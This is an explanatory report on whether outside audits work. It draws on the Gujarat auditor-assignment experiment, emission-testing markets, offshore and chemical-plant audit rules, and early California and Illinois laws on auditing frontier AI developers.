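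### Why disasters cannot give a failure rate

These cases show how audits fail, but not how often. They were investigated because a disaster followed, and audits that prevent disasters rarely lead to a hearing. When buyers or regulators require a pass, nearly every plant that stays in business and later causes harm will have passed an audit, however good the audits are.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 food plants are dangerous. If auditors catch 80 of them and buyers drop those plants until they are safe, any outbreak must come from one of the 20 that passed. If auditors catch none, it must come from one of the 100 that passed. In both cases investigators find a favourable report at every plant they trace an outbreak to, even though the audits prevented most of the danger in the first case.

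According to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, Primus conducted about 15,000 audits a year, and 98.7 per cent of the plants passed in 2010. The high pass rate may mean that the auditors were lenient, or that most farms were safe and prepared well. At that rate, a farm picked at random would almost certainly have passed, so the pass at Jensen Farms is weak evidence of how well Primus could tell safe farms from dangerous ones. Measuring that would require independent reinspections of farms selected without knowing which had caused harm.

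## Experiments on auditors paid by the firms they audit

In the Indian state of Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues organised independent reinspections of polluting factories that they had not selected because of any known harm. They also changed the way about half of the factories got their auditors, to test whether auditors reported falsely because they depended on their clients.

### Gujarat's audits before the experiment

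The Gujarat Pollution Control Board regulates about 20,000 plants. In 1996 the state's High Court, dissatisfied with what inspections had achieved, ordered plants with high pollution potential to be audited yearly by an outside firm. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollution in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the board.

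The court required audit teams to renew their certification every two years and limited each team to 15 plants a year. It also barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. If the board found a report inaccurate, it could decertify the auditor and void the auditor's reports for other plants. A plant that submitted no audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity.

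These rules did not prevent false reports. Auditors and plants told the economists that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or $200 to $300. Plants that stayed under the old system paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile factory cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors probably reported measurements they had not taken. The board considered the reports too unreliable to use and reviewed them mostly as a formality. Industry then asked the High Court to abolish the audits because the board did not follow up on them, but the court refused.

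### New rules for half the plants

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. The economists randomly chose 233 to follow new rules for the 2009 and 2010 audits and left the other 240 under the old system as a control group. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
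- A central pool of money raised for the study paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges back-checked a random 20 per cent of the auditor's readings. They measured the same pollutants at the same places, typically about ten days later, and did not announce their visits.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the more accurate half 52,500, which kept the average at 45,000.

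Late in the second year, the colleges also measured pollution at a sample of control plants. The auditors of these plants did not expect a back-check, and the results did not affect their pay or the board's decisions. About six months after the last audits, the economists surveyed pollution in both groups.

### False reports and real emissions

In the control group, auditors reported about 85 per cent of readings as within the legal limits, but back-checks found that 56 per cent were. Auditors therefore falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as compliant. They also tended to choose inconspicuous numbers. For particles in chimney gases, 73 per cent of their readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. Only 19 per cent of the back-checks fell in that range, and 59 per cent were above the limit.

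Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent, or 23 percentage points, but auditors still placed 39 per cent of particle readings just below the limit. The back-checks found 14 per cent of readings in that range.

Average pollution from the plants then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely readings vary between plants. One water test measures how much oxygen microbes use to break down the waste. A fall of 0.21 standard deviations on that test would be about 43 milligrams per litre for plants whose waste water received no further treatment, compared with an average of 191 and a legal limit of 30.

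Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and air pollution did not change detectably. Few additional plants came within the limits, because the reductions came almost entirely from the worst polluters. The board's penalties explain this fairly well, since a plant slightly over the limit risked little if its auditor reported honestly. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where its inspectors found pollution above ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where pollution was less than one and a half times the limit.

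The size of the reduction is less certain than its direction. Several control plants had extremely high readings, and capping the highest values lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues had reason to think the high readings were genuine, because the same plants had histories of violations. They also tentatively estimated the extra cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit of cleaner air and water at $7,300.

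Better auditing also could not help at the roughly 30 per cent of plants in each group that submitted no audit report in a given year. Some did not submit one because they disputed that the rule applied to them.

### The same auditors under two sets of rules

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, auditing plants assigned to them in one group and plants that had hired them in the other. Nine of the 42 firms did so in the first year and 15 of 34 in the second. The same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at an assigned plant than at a plant that had hired it.

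This makes it unlikely that the new rules simply attracted more honest or more competent firms. Higher income does not explain the difference either, since a firm could have spent the extra money on better work for all its clients. But a firm's incentives differed between the two kinds of plant. At an assigned plant, it received its fee whatever it reported and knew that someone might repeat its measurements. At a plant that had hired it, it could lose the next year's contract by reporting a high reading and had no reason to expect a back-check.

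The same-firm comparison becomes less precise after adjusting for real differences in pollution between plants, as measured by the back-checks. It still suggests that reports were more accurate at assigned plants, but the difference could plausibly be due to chance.

The experiment tested the new rules as a package, so its results cannot show how much each part contributed. Testing them separately would have needed many more plants. Accuracy pay may have had an effect of its own. Reported pollution at the treatment plants had been falling, but it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the control group when the accuracy bonus began at the start of the second year. The economists did not randomise the introduction of the bonus, however, so something else that happened at that time could have contributed.

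Tentative evidence also suggests that back-checks alone make audits more accurate. Audit firms that had recently been back-checked at a control plant reported more accurately at control plants afterwards, even though those plants still chose and paid them.

Duflo and colleagues argue that random assignment, adequate fees and back-checks depend on one another. Back-checks give weak incentives if plants still choose their auditors, because auditors known for leniency still attract business. Random assignment achieves little if the fee does not cover the cost of the work. If nobody checks the audits, an auditor can pocket a higher fee or pass some of it back to the plant.

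### When a false report pays

A simple model of the auditor's choice helps to explain why the old safeguards failed. Suppose honesty would lose the client with probability q, and the client's future fees are worth V. If the auditor shades the report, someone detects it with probability p and the auditor pays a penalty S. Shading pays when

q × V > p × S.

If an honest auditor has an even chance of losing the client, q = 0.5. Under the three-year limit, a newly hired auditor can hope for two more audits at 24,000 rupees each, so V = 48,000. Honesty then costs the auditor 24,000 rupees on average. If the chance of detection is 0.2, the penalty must exceed 120,000 rupees to make honesty the better choice.

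Gujarat's penalties may have been large enough in principle. A team with 15 clients took in about 360,000 rupees a year at the average price, and decertification would have ended that income. But the penalty mattered little when the board hardly used the reports and nobody repeated the measurements. If the chance of detection is one in a hundred, the penalty has to exceed 2.4 million rupees to outweigh a single fee of 24,000 rupees. The three-year limit reduced the value of keeping any one client, but an auditor known to be lenient could replace that client with another.

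Central assignment reduces q to zero, because the plant can no longer dismiss the auditor. In the basic model, even a small expected penalty is then enough. But an auditor can also save money by inventing readings, a temptation that assignment does not remove. Duflo and colleagues put the cost of travel, sampling and laboratory work at about 26,000 rupees per audit. Adding that saving to the left side of the inequality gives these results, with p still at 0.2:

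| Who chooses the auditor | What the auditor does | Gain from a false report (rupees) | Penalty needed to deter it (rupees) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant | Measures, then shades the result | 24,000 | 120,000 |
| Plant | Invents the result | 50,000 | 250,000 |
| Regulator | Measures, then shades the result | 0 | Any penalty |
| Regulator | Invents the result | 26,000 | 130,000 |

A bribe would raise the gain in every row, and a plant that expects closure might offer a large one. The model therefore supports combining assignment with back-checks. But it is only a rough guide to the experiment, because auditors already reported more truthfully in the first year, when nobody had specified a penalty. They may have feared decertification or exclusion from the second year's work.

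The experiment lasted two years, so it could not show whether the back-checkers would eventually collude with the auditors. According to 3ie, which funds evaluations of development programmes and helped pay for the study, the board responded to the findings by changing its regulations to make audits independent.

### More inspections in Gujarat

The same economists also tested a simpler remedy, sending the board's own inspectors more often. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes a trial, run alongside the audit experiment, that doubled the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of plants and assigned the extra visits at random. The extra inspections improved compliance only slightly.

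In a 2014 version of the paper, Duflo and colleagues reported that plants in the treatment group were more than twice as likely to be inspected, and more than twice as likely to be cited for breaking pollution standards. But the board was no more likely to find the extreme polluters, those at five times the limit, so counting only inspections and citations would have made the trial look more successful than it was.

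When the board chose which plants to inspect, half of them received less than one inspection a year, while those it expected to pollute most might receive ten. Duflo and colleagues estimated that these targeted inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, based on a statistical model fitted to the trial rather than a direct comparison of two groups. They also found that the board had poor information about pollution, so better monitoring could have made its targeting even more effective.

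Random selection can therefore be right for back-checks, which test the auditor, because the auditor should not be able to predict which readings someone will repeat. It can be wasteful for ordinary inspections, which are meant to find dangerous plants, because inspectors who know something about the plants can find them more often than random selection would.

### Competition among vehicle emission testers

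In the model, more competition raises q, because a dissatisfied client can more easily go elsewhere. Researchers can check this on a much larger scale with car emission tests. New York State licenses private garages to perform the tests at a fixed price, so they cannot attract drivers by charging less. But a garage can earn far more from a driver's later repairs than from the test, which gives it a reason to keep the driver happy.

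*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010. Drivers whose cars failed were 11 per cent less likely to return to the same station the next year. Each additional station within 0.2 miles raised the chance of a pass by about 0.07 percentage points. Because only 7 per cent of cars failed, this increase amounts to passing about one in every hundred cars that would otherwise have failed.

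The study was observational, and busy areas might have had cleaner cars. Bennett and colleagues therefore looked for cases where competition should have had no effect. Stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles did not become more lenient when other stations were nearby. Competition also had little effect on the results of newer cars, for which stricter test rules made it harder to hide a fault by clearing the car's computer codes. Stations in their first year responded to nearby rivals about four times as strongly as established ones. This difference is hard to explain by cleaner cars, but makes sense if new stations were using leniency to win customers.

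In 2010 the state's officials carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover checks, at least one for every station, and revoked or suspended 175 licences, but this was evidently not enough to stop the leniency.

Tighter standards may not help if inspectors can manipulate the test. Pierce and Snyder's *Discretion and manipulation by experts* found that when a state lowered its emission limits, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately.

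*Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026), a newer study from Chile, finds a much larger effect of competition. The Chilean government decides how many firms may inspect cars in each local market and selects them by public tender. The study uses more than 15 million inspections of cars at least ten years old, and compares results for the same cars and firms before and after a competitor arrived. A new competitor raised the pass rate at existing firms by nearly 10 percentage points. For the emissions part of the inspection alone, the pass rate rose from 90 to about 95 per cent, which means firms rejected about half as many polluting cars.

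The effect was largest where a single firm had previously served the whole market. Barahona and colleagues think this explains the small effect found in New York, where most stations already had competitors and adding another made little difference. When they applied the New York method to Santiago, which also has many competing stations, they also found almost no effect.

The study also reports that air pollution rose by about 20 per cent in markets with a new competitor, but found no effect on road accidents. The pollution figure is less convincing than the pass rates because the government added firms mainly where the number of cars was growing, and more cars would pollute the air even with honest inspections.

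Barahona and colleagues recommend giving each market to a single firm, or assigning drivers to a station and charging those who want to switch. Either would reduce q to nearly zero, as central assignment did in Gujarat. The single firm would still compete for the contract, but the government would decide instead of drivers whether it kept the work. A monopoly may be less suitable where an inspector depends on one or two large clients, because each would have much more influence than a single driver.

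### Factory auditors and randomly assigned accountants

Many clothing and electronics brands hire private auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers worldwide. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when someone on the team had visited the supplier before, when the team had less experience or training, and when all its members were men.

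These comparisons use existing audits, with no back-check to establish the true number of violations. A supplier might have fewer violations on a second visit because it corrected the faults found on the first. Still, the payoff model predicts the observed link with who paid. The links with training and team make-up suggest that money is only part of the explanation, and that changing who pays would leave other sources of error in place.

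Italy also provides evidence on random assignment, from a reform that stopped local politicians choosing their municipality's financial auditor. Auditors were instead assigned at random, starting at different times in different municipalities. Vannutelli, in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, found that the change broke the connections between auditors and mayors. Municipalities then improved their budget surpluses and repaid more debt, helped by a large increase in their capacity to raise taxes. The reform tests assignment by itself more closely than the Gujarat experiment does, because it centred on how auditors got the job. But it concerned public accounts, and better finances are only indirect evidence that the audits became more accurate.

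### From measurements to judgements

Back-checks worked well in Gujarat partly because pollution is easy to measure twice. The auditor and the back-checker used the same methods at the same outlet within a couple of weeks of each other, so the economists could turn the difference between their readings into a score. By contrast, two competent engineers examining a new flight control system, or two reviewers judging whether managers discourage bad news, may honestly disagree.

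Honest disagreement between experts makes penalties less effective. Suppose a second expert reviews one audit in five and disagrees with an honest auditor 20 per cent of the time and with a lenient one 50 per cent of the time. If the regulator penalises every disagreement, the honest auditor has a 4 per cent chance of a penalty and the lenient one 10 per cent. Only the difference of 6 percentage points deters leniency. With 24,000 rupees at stake, as in the earlier example, the penalty would have to exceed 400,000 rupees instead of 120,000. The honest auditor would then lose at least 16,000 rupees per audit on average, two-thirds of the ordinary fee in Gujarat. Many good auditors might leave, and those who stayed would have a reason to report what they expected the second expert to report.

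Experts can also agree and be wrong, as successive consultants at Oroville Dam were about the rock. Back-checks can show that an auditor departed from the agreed method, but not that the method leaves out the main danger.

Some parts of an auditor's judgement can still be checked. A second team can confirm that the auditor visited the site, read the original test data and interviewed the people named in the report. A regulator can also plant a known fault and see whether the auditor reports it, an approach similar to an idea from economic theory that Duflo and colleagues cite. For example, the regulator might insert a wrong load figure into a set of bridge calculations, then correct it before anyone builds from them. This tests whether auditors find and report the kinds of fault that the regulator already knows about.

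Random assignment and central payment do not depend on measurement, so a regulator could use them for engineers, management reviewers or AI evaluators. Auditors would no longer fear losing a client, even where no back-check is possible. But in complex audits, auditors need time to learn how an organisation works, and frequent reassignment would waste that knowledge. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in such cases. Longer assignments would also give them more time to become friendly with the organisation's staff, and the factory audits suggest that familiarity may make an auditor more lenient.

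## Audit rules for chemical plants and offshore drilling since 2010

Two American mandates require outside audits of how well a company manages danger. These judgments are harder to verify with a second check than the pollution readings in Gujarat. One mandate covers oil and gas operators in federal waters, and accredited auditors have worked under it since 2015. The other covers chemical plants that have had a serious accident, but no plant has yet had to comply with it. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted this mandate in 2017, repealed it in 2019, restored it in 2024 and proposed in 2026 to weaken or remove it again.

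### Offshore rules after Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010 a well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon. The explosion killed 11 people and destroyed the rig, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days.

Safety management systems were then voluntary offshore. The American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's main trade association, had published a recommended practice, and the federal regulator encouraged operators to follow it. The regulator had studied its accident reports and traced most accidents to four areas: hazard analysis, operating procedures, the condition of equipment, and the management of change, which means reviewing the risks of new equipment, staff or methods before introducing them. In 2009 the regulator proposed to make only these four parts of a safety management system compulsory.

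*Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2010), issued by BOEMRE, the US offshore regulator at the time, after the Deepwater Horizon blowout, required every operator to develop a full Safety and Environmental Management System (SEMS). Operators had to have one by November 2011 and submit a first audit by November 2013. They could use their own qualified staff as auditors.

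The regulator's successor, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), tightened this in a second rule in April 2013. Since June 2015 an accredited audit firm has had to lead every audit. The operator chooses and pays the firm, and sends BSEE an audit plan at least 30 days ahead. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, BSEE can change which platforms the auditors will visit, which makes it harder for an operator to show them only its best ones. The operator must send BSEE the audit report within 60 days of the audit, along with a plan for correcting the faults. It must repeat the audit at least every three years, and BSEE can order extra audits.

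### Who accredits the offshore auditors

BSEE's 2011 proposal would have kept an operator's own people off the audit team. Companies objected that there were too few skilled independent auditors and that their own staff understood their systems best. BSEE softened the independence requirement in the final rule, so only the team leader has to be independent of the operator and the other members can be its employees. BSEE also gave the industry two years to find and train more auditors.

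BSEE also chose not to approve auditors itself. Commenters wanted the Center for Offshore Safety, which API had set up after the blowout, to approve them, and BSEE agreed. BSEE now approves an accreditation body, which accredits the audit firms. According to Offshore's *SEMS, safety audits loom large after recent government mandates*, the center was the first such body and, in 2015, the only one. The center also wrote the auditor qualification standard used in the Code of Federal Regulations.

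API and its center therefore supplied the safety standard, the auditors' standard and the accreditation. The national commission that investigated the blowout had warned against a similar arrangement. It wanted an industry safety institute modelled on the nuclear industry's INPO but separate from API, because API also lobbies for oil companies. eCFR's *Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS)* (2026), which includes amendments made in June 2026, still defines an accreditation body as an "independent third-party organization". That overstates the independence of a trade association's safety center. However, BSEE receives every audit report, so it can at least see what the auditors found.

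### Four rounds of offshore audits

The first round seemed to go well. Seventy-three operators met the deadline, and BSEE cited the 12 that did not, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *BSEE cites 12 offshore operators for not meeting SEMS deadline*. Slides published by the California State Lands Commission (2018) report visits to 447 facilities and a compliance rate of 96 per cent.

That rate is weak evidence about safety. BSEE (2014) reviewed the first round and concluded that statistical analysis of the reports was not appropriate because auditors had worked and reported in such different ways. Oil & Gas Journal's *OTC* describes submissions ranging from a blank spreadsheet to a narrative as detailed as a financial audit. BSEE recognised that recorded faults can be a sign of a thorough audit, but some operators feared that it would treat any fault in the report as proof of a deficient system,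 and that fear encourages auditor shopping.

Later audits, led by accredited firms, produced more useful information. BSEE's *SEMS successes, challenges and recommendations based on analysis of 3rd round SEMS*, which covers audits from mid-2017 to mid-2020, reports more deficiencies among operators with older platforms in less than 200 metres of water than among those working mainly in deep water. This difference suggests where BSEE might send its own inspectors. Some common findings concerned paperwork. BSEE's *Common Operator Deficiencies Discovered by Safety Environmental Management System (SEMS) Audits*, which draws on audits of 41 operators, lists, for example, the lack of a documented process for reviewing the system every year.

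After the fourth round, BSEE (2024) reported improvement in 12 of the system's 17 elements. The other five still had many deficiencies, in a pattern similar to earlier rounds, and BSEE described progress as stalled. One of the five was management of change, which the regulator had identified before Deepwater Horizon as a leading cause of accidents.

BSEE also found that auditors rarely looked at several kinds of well work that the SEMS rules cover, including sealing and abandoning wells. This gap is serious because the crew of Deepwater Horizon were preparing to abandon their well temporarily when it blew out. The audits became narrower than the law without any amendment to the rule, and BSEE was in a good position to notice because it receives each audit plan in advance.

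These reviews can't show whether the audits prevent accidents. A rise in recorded deficiencies may mean worse platforms or stricter auditors. No blowout on the scale of Deepwater Horizon has occurred in American waters since 2010, but such disasters were rare before the audits too. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Offshore Safety and Environmental Management Systems*, a National Academies expert committee advised that any method of judging these systems would need government inspectors to keep visiting the platforms.

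### From West, Texas to the repeal of 2019

On 17 April 2013, a fire at a fertiliser store in West, Texas, caused ammonium nitrate to explode. Mondaq's *From West, Texas, To Washington, DC* (2026) reports that the explosion killed 15 people, 12 of them first responders, and damaged or destroyed more than 150 buildings. President Obama ordered federal agencies to improve the safety of chemical facilities, and the EPA began to revise its Risk Management Program.

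The programme applies to about 11,500 facilities that hold large quantities of listed toxic or flammable substances. Since 1996, all but the least hazardous have had to audit their own compliance every three years, and they may use their own employees. Investigations by the Chemical Safety Board, an independent federal agency, helped persuade the EPA that poor self-audits had made some accidents worse. On 13 January 2017, a week before President Trump took office, the EPA published a rule that required an outside audit after a reportable accident. Reportable accidents are mainly those that kill or injure people, cause significant damage or force neighbours to evacuate or shelter.

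The new audits would probably not have prevented the explosion that prompted them, because ammonium nitrate is not on the EPA's list of regulated substances and the audit requirement applies only after a plant has had an accident.

The new administration postponed the rule's effective date to February 2019 while it reconsidered the rule. Community groups, several states and the steelworkers' union challenged the delay, and a federal appeals court struck it down in August 2018 in *Air Alliance Houston v. EPA*. The court held that the Clean Air Act allows the EPA to suspend a rule for no more than three months during reconsideration, and that the agency had not properly justified its change of position.

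The challengers won their case against the delay, which brought the 2017 rule into effect, but plants did not have to comply with its audit requirement until March 2021. The court had also confirmed that the EPA could change the programme's requirements through the normal process of proposal, comment and final rule. The agency did this in December 2019 and repealed the audit requirement 15 months before the compliance date, so no plant had to hire an auditor under the 2017 rule. The EPA preferred to deal with individual plants through enforcement.

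### The 2017, 2024 and 2026 texts

The EPA restored the audit requirement in March 2024. It had first proposed audits mainly for plants with two accidents in five years, but after public comments it returned to a threshold of one accident. It argued that a community should not have to suffer a second accident before an objective outsider examined the plant.

In February 2026, under the second Trump administration, EPA published two alternatives. The first would remove the outside audits, and the second would keep a weaker version for ten years. *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (EPA, 2026) describes the second alternative and the rule's history.

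| Subject | 2017 rule | 2024 rule | Second option of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents that trigger an audit | One | One | Two within five years |
| Audit ordered by the regulator because of dangerous conditions | Yes | Yes | No |
| Auditors barred from later employment with the owner | For two years | For two years | No bar |
| Findings go to the company's board | Yes | Yes | No |
| Audit information goes to the EPA | Not routinely | Not routinely | Yes |
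| Duty begins | March 2021 | May 2027 | Three years after the final rule |
| Duty ends | No end date | No end date | Ten years after it begins |

In all three versions of the rule, the owner chooses and pays the auditor. As in offshore audits, the audit team's leader must be independent, but the team can include the company's own employees, such as engineers from a sister plant. The 2017 rule also excluded auditors who had done design or consulting work for the owner in the previous two years. In 2024 the EPA told commenters worried about a shortage of auditors that its new version allowed more flexibility in choosing them.

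The 2024 rule gives the owner 90 days to decide how to respond to each finding. A senior officer must certify the response and can face prosecution for a knowingly false statement. This makes the findings hard for managers to ignore, but the regulator may never see them unless it asks. The second option would improve on both earlier rules on this point by having the EPA collect information on the audits. The agency has not yet decided whether that would include the findings.

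The EPA wants to end the two-year employment bar partly because it has no data showing the bar reduces accidents. It also worries that the bar discourages experts, who might lose work at every plant a large company owns. That concern is reasonable for a small profession. But the lack of data on this bar is weak evidence that the hope of a job does not make auditors lenient.

The agency also argues for repeal on the grounds that its own changes of position since 2017 have left companies uncertain about what the law will require. Companies do need to plan, but by this reasoning each reversal makes the next one easier to defend. The delays to Europe's medical device rules at least left the new requirements in law.

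A 7 August note from the law firm Spencer Fane, *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026), still describes the changes as a proposal. Unless the EPA finalizes them first, the 2024 audit requirement takes effect on 10 May 2027.

### Cost, scarce auditors, security and duplicate checks

Industry's cost argument is much stronger against other parts of the 2024 rule than against the audits. The EPA expects its 2026 proposal to save companies about $235 million to $240 million a year. Removing the audits would save about $7.5 million, roughly 3 per cent of the gross savings. About 85 per cent comes from relaxing a separate duty to study and adopt safer technologies. If accidents stayed at their 2023 level of 81 and each led to one audit, an audit would cost roughly $90,000. That is a noticeable expense for a small plant, but only plants that have had an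 accident would pay it.

BSEE's estimate for offshore audits was lower, at $1.25 million a year for independent auditors across about 130 operators, or about $29,000 for each three-yearly audit. For comparison, it cited a 1987 blowout that cost $274 million.

Chemical companies also argued that there are too few qualified auditors. The EPA concedes that it doesn't know how many there are. In 2016, a panel reviewing similar plans at the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) asked for more study of the question. The offshore industry also objected before 2013 that there were too few auditors, but its audits went ahead, with a two-year preparation period and mixed teams. There are far fewer offshore operators than chemical plants, but the chemical rule would require an audit only after an accident, perhaps 80 to 150 times a year at recent accident rates.

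The security argument is about public disclosure and gives little reason to oppose the audits, whose findings go to the company. Companies warned that terrorists could use the information that plants must share with their neighbours, and the EPA relied on this in 2019 when it repealed the disclosure requirements. Unions and state attorneys general were among the supporters of disclosure in 2024. In 2026 the agency said it knew of no new data linking the release of such information to crime. It also cited research that found no terrorist attack on a North American process plant since the 1970s.

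Companies can more plausibly say that the audits duplicate other checks. Plants already audit themselves and investigate the root causes of accidents, and many must follow a similar OSHA standard. The EPA adds that a poor outside audit could divert staff from real dangers, but it still believes that some plants do not audit themselves adequately. Adam Finkel, a former director of health standards at OSHA, told The New Lede (*As chemical accidents surge, watchdog warns of looming safety rollbacks*) that OSHA's requirements are always weaker than the EPA's, so aligning the two lowers the standard.

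### Accident trends without audits

The EPA's main evidence against the audits is that reportable accidents fell from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023. The number of registered facilities also fell slightly, but accidents per thousand facilities still dropped by about 40 per cent, from 11.9 to 7.0. The agency concludes that many plants already had successful safety programmes.

Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) objects that these figures end before the main parts of the 2024 rule took effect. It also counts 335 accidents over the period that affected people or property outside the plant. Outside audits did not cause the decline, because nobody had to carry them out during that period, and the decline cannot show how many of the remaining accidents they would have prevented.

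By contrast, accidental releases reported to the Chemical Safety Board rose from 83 in 2021 to 131 in 2025, according to Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility, a watchdog group that opposes the 2026 proposal. These reports cover a different set of accidents from the EPA's, and the reporting duty was still new in 2021, so part of the rise may come from companies learning to report.

The EPA also says it cannot predict which plants will have a second accident, although its own figures give some indication. Of 801 facilities that had an accident between 2004 and 2013, 35 per cent had another within ten years. Only about 6 per cent of all facilities had any accident between 2014 and 2023. A plant that has had one accident is therefore more than five times as likely as the average plant to have an accident in the following decade. Some of the difference must come from size, since a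 large refinery has more that can go wrong than a small cold store. A single accident is still a reasonable way to choose plants for an audit, although about two-thirds of those chosen would not have had another accident within ten years even without one.

The second option would run for ten years to test whether the audits work, partly by comparing each plant's accidents before and after. That comparison would make the audits look more effective than they are. Suppose a plant averages one accident every five years. Random variation alone gives it about a one in four chance of two or more in a given five-year period. If the EPA then orders an audit, the plant will probably return to its average of one, and the audit will seem to have cut accidents by at least half even if it had no effect.

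A fairer test would be to audit a random half of the eligible plants first, much as the Gujarat experiment changed the rules for a random half of the factories. The sample would still be small, because only 57 facilities had more than one accident between 2019 and 2023. The EPA had the same difficulty when it tried to judge New Jersey's safer-technology rules, because the state's relevant industries had at most two accidents a year, too few to support a conclusion. Auditors' findings and the speed of repairs would give more information than accident counts alone.

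The EPA already has some of this information from outside audits it required in settlements with individual companies. It says those audits brought clear benefits, but it has not used the results as evidence of which other plants should be audited.

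## Audit rules for frontier AI in 2025 and 2026

Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. By early December 2026, Illinois had passed a law requiring yearly outside audits of these companies from 2028. California had begun to regulate AI auditors but did not require anyone to hire one. In Europe, developers that signed a code of practice had agreed to outside evaluations, with some exceptions. The leading American developers had also promised outside audits in an agreement with the White House, but no regulator can enforce it. Stricter mandates were still only proposals, in a bill in Congress and in recommendations to California's legislature.

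### California's published safety frameworks

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required frontier developers to undergo a yearly outside audit from 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. He then asked a group of researchers for advice, and state senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, based a narrower bill, SB 53, on their report. SB 53 would originally have required audits from 2030, but according to a California Assembly analysis, legislators dropped this requirement in response to opposition.

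The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress, which represent technology companies, opposed the bill in mid-2025, according to another analysis by the California Assembly. The California Chamber of Commerce and several trade associations opposed it unless the legislature amended it. Newsom signed the version without audits in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

SB 53's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is roughly the risk that a single event will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Before releasing a new model, the developer must publish a report that summarises its risk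 assessments and describes the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days.

On signing the law, the Governor of California (2025) explained that it protects employees who disclose serious dangers and lets the attorney general seek a civil penalty from a company that breaks the rules. The California Legislature exempted incident reports from public records requests.

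Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) call this approach "trust but verify" in their paper of the same name. Companies hold much of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. Under SB 53, however, almost all the evidence comes from the company. Suppose a company's framework promises two weeks of testing before each release to see whether the model can help with biological weapons, and a manager cuts this to three days. The published summary might look much the same, and the state would probably learn of the change only if an employee came forward.

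### Registration and credentials for auditors

In September 2026, California passed two laws on AI auditors. AB 1405 requires them to register with the state, and SB 813 creates a voluntary credential for those with particular expertise. Mondaq points out that neither law requires a developer to have an audit.

AB 1405 applies to audits of the controls that a company needs in order to comply with California law. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct such an audit in the state without registering. The law also sets rules for the work:

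- The auditor may not have an interest that could reasonably impair its objectivity, and may not evaluate its own earlier work.
- Nobody who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the client in the previous 12 months may work on it.
- The report must describe the results, the limits of the audit, any remedies and whether the client followed its own internal safety standards.
- The auditor must keep reports and supporting documents for at least ten years.

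The state can deregister an auditor that breaks these rules and refer the case to the attorney general. Mondaq's account mentions no ban on auditors taking a job with the client afterwards, though the EPA's 2017 and 2024 rules for chemical plants included one.

The definition of a covered audit may leave out much of the work that outside evaluators now do. A check that a developer followed its SB 53 framework would probably count. A test of whether a new model can break into computer networks might not, because it examines the model's capabilities rather than the company's compliance with a state law.

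To be designated an independent verification organization (IVO) under SB 813, an auditor must show that it can assess AI risks and choose suitable methods. An IVO must report every year on its methods, governance and funding sources. According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the plan would have had a new commission set standards. Under the final law, the Government Operations Agency, an existing state department, designates IVOs.

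SB 813 gives developers a modest reason to volunteer for an audit. If somebody sues over harm from an AI model, the developer's audit under the law is relevant to the case but does not decide it. This could encourage developers to shop for lenient auditors, because a favourable report is more useful in court than a critical one. The law also tells the agency to avoid duplicate work by accepting earlier assessments that meet similar requirements. This saves money, but auditors could adopt an old mistake, as the consultants at Oroville Dam did, and the agency will have to prevent that.

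Nine days after signing the bills, Newsom brought several deadlines forward. *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026) gives the agency until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for IVOs and until 1 December 2027 to set up the register. It also asks the agency to consult national experts on four stricter measures: placing IVOs inside developers' laboratories, having them verify developers' safety documents, requiring a tested way to shut models down, and making companies report more kinds of loss of control.

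### Illinois, New York and the European code

Illinois went further than California by making audits compulsory. According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, SB 315 requires frontier developers to have independent audits every year and sets rules on access, record-keeping and publication. Developers must also publish a safety framework, update it annually and release summaries of their risk assessments.

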